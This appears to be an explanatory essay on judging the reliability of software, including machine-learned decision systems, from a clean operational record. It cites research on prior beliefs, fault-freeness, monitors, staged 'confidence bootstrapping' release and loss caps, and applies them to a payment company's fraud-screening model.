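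Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, asked how much of a clean record carries over to a new version or a new city. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed. If the developer is certain that the new version is no worse, no more miles are needed. If the developer is 99% sure, the new version needs another 19 million miles, and if 80% sure, another 170 million. The 170 million exceeds the original 69 million because the developer started with 90% confidence that the old version met a demanding target, but is only 80% confident that the new one is no worse than the old.

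### Where the belief can come from

For vehicles, Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The assessor then asks what fraction of similar systems, verified in the same way, turned out to have no dangerous faults. The assessor lowers that figure if there are doubts about the historical data and raises it after simulated driving without failures.

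The payment company could combine a proof about the code around its model, a replay of the archive and the live record of earlier versions. If it relied on a track record alone, the record would have to be long. Under the rule that a method with $n$ successes in $n$ attempts has a chance of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of succeeding again, eight successes support 90% confidence. But each success must be a product shown to fail at most once in 10 million decisions, which takes 30 million decisions without a failure. One company would need 41 years to collect that many for a single product. A vendor with 1,000 customers of the same size would need 15 days, provided the customers notice their losses and report them.

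Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, examined what can be learned from earlier products. In one example, an assessor starts with a 5% doubt that a development process produces fault-free software at least 90% of the time. The example assumes that faulty products fail once in 1,000 tests. If ten earlier products each pass 10,000 tests, the doubt falls to 2.1%. Running a hundred times as many tests on the same ten products doesn't reduce it further, because 10,000 tests already expose nearly all faulty products. If 50 products each pass 10,000 tests, the doubt falls to 0.05%.

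Few vendors have 50 comparable products. The products also have to be similar in how they were built, ideally by the same team, with the same tools and checks and under similar deadlines. A vendor that has just switched to a new kind of model can't count products built on the old one without explaining why they are still relevant.

#### Does the prior assume the conclusion?

The company was 90% sure before the run and 95% sure afterwards, so 415 days of clean decisions only halved its doubt. A sceptic could fairly object that the company assumed what it set out to prove. When a run is too short to settle the matter alone, most of the confidence has to come from other sources.

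A company that releases software after a short run already relies on a prior belief, usually without stating it. Writing the belief down lets other people challenge it. The 2018 study describes how a regulator and the operator of a nuclear plant might negotiate over each assumption instead of arguing about the final claim. In one example, they start with somewhat different doubts and, after seeing the same evidence from 50 products, end with doubts of 0.12% and 0.05%. In another, they also disagree about how likely the process is to produce faulty software that passes the tests, and their final doubts are 11% and 0.05%, so they know which assumption to investigate.

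Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for Britain's defence laboratory, recommend listing "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be unsupported, such as a missing hazard or inadequate test coverage. They also suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. The payment company could ask its fraud team to write the counter-case, since the vendor benefits from a high prior.

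Stating the belief openly makes it easier to criticise, but isn't evidence for it. If the company can't explain why it is 90% confident, it should use the rule of three.

### How the remaining doubt affects early risk

Even if the 90% confidence is well founded, the 10% chance that the claim is wrong accounts for nearly all the risk when the software first goes live. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) calculates that risk as the claimed failure rate times the probability that the claim is right, plus the worst plausible rate times the probability that it is wrong.

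If the payment company's claim is wrong, suppose the software could fail as often as once in 10,000 decisions. The risk per decision is then

$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{99{,}000}$$

This is ten times the tolerable rate, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Making the main claim a hundred times stronger would reduce the total by less than 1%. The company would gain much more from what Strigini (2025) calls a backup claim, which still holds if the main claim is wrong. If the company could show that even then its software fails at most once in 100,000 decisions, the total would fall to about 1 in 920,000.

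Clean operation also reduces this risk, because very bad software would soon fail. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed the method for calculating the reduction. With the company's 90% belief, the highest possible average failure rate falls to 1 in 1,000,000 after about 44,000 clean decisions, or 22 days. But the chance that the software exceeds its limit could still be nearly 10%, so the average is enough only for a company that can treat losses as an ordinary cost.

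The two questions also have different least favourable priors. If the company had reused the prior from the first calculation, it would have put the average rate at about 1 in 5 million before observing any decisions.

### Software that may have no faults

Some software is simple enough that it may contain no fault capable of causing a severe failure. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the chance that software survives $n$ decisions as

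$$p + (1-p)(1-q)^n$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the software has no such fault, and $q$ is its failure rate if it has one. The second term shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, because faulty software eventually fails. The first term doesn't depend on $n$, because fault-free software survives a run of any length.

Suppose $p$ is 90% and $q$ is 1 in 100,000. The chance of running without a failure is then 90.01% for one year and 90.00% for five years. For software known to fail at exactly the tolerable rate, the chance is 48% for one year and 3% for five.

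Let $p$ be the probability that the software is fault-free, and $q$ the probability that faulty software fails on any one decision. To predict reliability after a clean run, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, use the value of $q$ that gives the worst prediction. If $p$ is 50%, a clean year gives at least an 83% chance of another. If $p$ is 90%, the chance is at least 97%. An assessor who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely would give even odds. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against assuming that every value of $q$ is equally likely, because a few clean decisions would then almost rule out a fault. The assumption can seem pessimistic because it makes faulty software fail half the time on average.

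A single failure reduces $p$ to zero, which invalidates the argument. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage because people normally withdraw a supposedly faultless product after a failure and look for the cause.

#### Can this apply to learned systems?

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) consider a failure rate of exactly zero generally implausible for complex control software that relies on machine learning. It is even less plausible for a language model that can answer the same request differently each time. The paper offers two ways to keep part of the argument.

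One option is to replace "no faults" with a failure rate so low that it hardly matters over the period in question. For example, the payment company is 90% sure that its software fails in at most 1 in 10 million decisions. If so, the chance of a failure in 6,000 decisions is at most 0.06%, and the company can treat the software as faultless over that period. Over a year the chance is up to 7%, which is too large to ignore.

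The other is to claim freedom from faults only for a simple monitor that can overrule the learned system. The 2018 study describes a formula in which the chance that both fail on a given decision is at most the learned system's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If the payment model fails once in 100,000 decisions, and there is a 10% chance that the monitor would miss any of those failures, the chance that both fail is at most 1 in 1,000,000. These two numbers can be multiplied, unlike the failure rates of two ordinary programs, because the formula already assumes that an imperfect monitor fails whenever the model does.

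Both the monitor's code and its task have to be simple. A rule that blocks every payment to a recently changed bank account is easy to verify, but it won't stop a fraud that uses an old account.

### Releasing the system in stages

Rushby and colleagues use the survival formula to explain how regulators can approve a new airliner. The current guidance on aviation software, DO-178C, sets 71 assurance objectives for the most critical software and 26 for a much less critical class. Meeting the objectives can make an assessor more confident that the software has no dangerous faults, though it doesn't measure a failure rate. Flight tests then add perhaps 1,000 clean flights. A successful type may make 100 million to a billion flights, so 1,000 are far too few to guard against the possibility that the software has a fault.

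The regulator initially needs to be confident only about the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than about all those flights at once. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. The argument fits how aviation works, but in 2014 it was still a hypothesis. Rushby and colleagues proposed testing it by asking certifiers, for example, how many of 100 systems that had met a group of objectives would ever fail because of a flaw those objectives were meant to prevent.

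#### Confidence bootstrapping

In the 2022 paper, Bishop and colleagues turn this idea into a rule they call confidence bootstrapping. The next stage may contain at most $k$ times the clean exposure so far, where $k$ depends on the probability $p$ that the system is fault-free and on the confidence required. For 95% confidence that a stage will pass without a failure:

| Largest next stage, as a multiple of clean exposure so far | Required probability of being fault-free |
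|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

A developer who wants to make predictions far into the future needs almost as much confidence before the run as after it. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not create evidence out of thin air".

In one of the paper's examples, a developer is 80% sure that its cars are safe enough and wants 90% confidence in each stage, so $k = 3$. It drives one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those 13 clean vehicle-months support another 39, or 4.3 months with nine cars.

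A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If a vendor adds the same number of customers every month, total exposure grows with the square of time. After a clean period $t$, the allowance lasts for a further period $h$, where

$$(t+h)^2 = (k+1)\,t^2 \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = \left(\sqrt{k+1}-1\right)t$$

With $k = 5$, a clean year covers about the next 17 months, instead of the five years it would cover if the number of customers stayed the same.

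#### A schedule for the payment company

Unlike a car maker, the payment company can let its software make live decisions on some requests while it keeps making shadow decisions on the rest, so the company still collects 2,000 decisions a day. The schedule below uses the 90% belief and allows at most a 5% chance of a live failure in each stage. The last column uses the worst case for the 10% doubt and assumes that good software fails once in 10 million decisions.

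| Days | Share of requests decided live | Live decisions | Clean decisions beforehand | Highest chance of a live failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | None | 0 | 0 | None |
| 61–120 | 5% | 6,000 | 120,000 | 0.3% |
| 121–240 | 25% | 60,000 | 240,000 | 1.5% |
| 241–415 | 50% | 175,000 | 480,000 | 2.9% |
| 416–595 | 100% | 360,000 | 830,000 | 4.9% |

By day 415 the company has the 830,000 clean decisions it needs for 95% confidence in its limit. If it had gone fully live on the first day, the chance of a failure in the first year could have been as high as 16%.

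The company should choose the live requests at random, because results from a stage of easy invoices would be a poor guide to the next stage. Shadow decisions also can't show how fraudsters will respond once the software can pay them. If only live decisions counted as evidence, the 25% stage would follow just 6,000 clean decisions, and the highest chance of a failure would be 7.9% instead of 1.5%, so a cautious company would make that stage smaller.

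The same belief can't support ever longer stages. However long its clean record, software that fails once in 10 million decisions has a 5% chance of failing within about the next 513,000 decisions. To authorise a stage longer than that, the company needs stronger evidence about the software, so it should continue testing after the release.

It should write the rules for stopping before the first live decision:

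- Staff take back every decision after a confirmed severe failure, whether it was live or in shadow.
- The software returns to the previous stage if reviewers catch fewer planted frauds than the plan assumed, or if near misses rise sharply.
- A new version goes back into shadow unless a replay shows that it adds no failures.
- No stage starts early, however good the record looks.

The first rule works only if the company still has enough trained staff to take over.

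### Limiting the harm when the rate remains unknown

If the company can't defend any prior, it can still release the software if it limits how much each failure can cost. It already tolerates one failure in 1,000,000 decisions at an average cost of $250,000, which is an expected loss of $182,500 a year. After 120,000 clean decisions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 40,000 on the failure rate, or about 18 failures a year. If the software can't release more than $10,000 at a time, those failures would cost at most about $182,500 a year, the same as the loss the company already tolerates.

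As long as reviewers find no irrecoverable payments, the cap can rise in proportion to the number of decisions, reaching $250,000 after 3 million. But the company now has to count every such payment, however small. If reviewers found four in the first 120,000 decisions, the upper bound on the rate would triple and the cap would have to fall to about $3,300.

The company also needs a daily limit on the total that the software can send to new or recently changed accounts, because a fraudster can get around a cap on each payment by sending 50 invoices. The most the company can lose this way is the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before someone notices. With a limit of $20,000 a day and a thorough check every five days, that is $100,000. If fraud goes unnoticed for 90 days, it is $1.8 million. Unlike the cap on each payment, this limit doesn't depend on an estimate of the failure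 rate.

The company can also reduce the loss by holding payments overnight, which gives staff time to stop mistaken ones. It can let the software pay only regular suppliers, at accounts the company has used before, and then deduct any mistaken payment from the supplier's next invoice.

Human approval suits the payments that remain too large or too hard to recover. At 20 large requests a day, the staff have time to check each one properly. They should decide before they see the software's recommendation, or they may agree with it without checking.

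### What each record can authorise

The table assumes that reviewers would have recognised every failure, and that the software and the mix of requests stay the same.

| What the run showed | What the company may authorise |
|---|---|
| A confirmed severe failure | No live decisions until the software has met the rule set in advance for failures |
| 120,000 clean decisions, with no defensible prior | Payments up to $10,000, with a daily limit on new accounts; staff approve the rest |
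| 120,000 clean decisions and a defensible 90% prior | A random 5% of requests for 60 days |
| 480,000 clean decisions and the same prior | Half of all requests for 175 days |
| 830,000 clean decisions and the same prior | All requests, for six months at a time |
| 3 million clean decisions, with no prior | All requests, with continued monitoring |
| A clean record that lacks an important condition, such as an outage | No live decisions in that condition |
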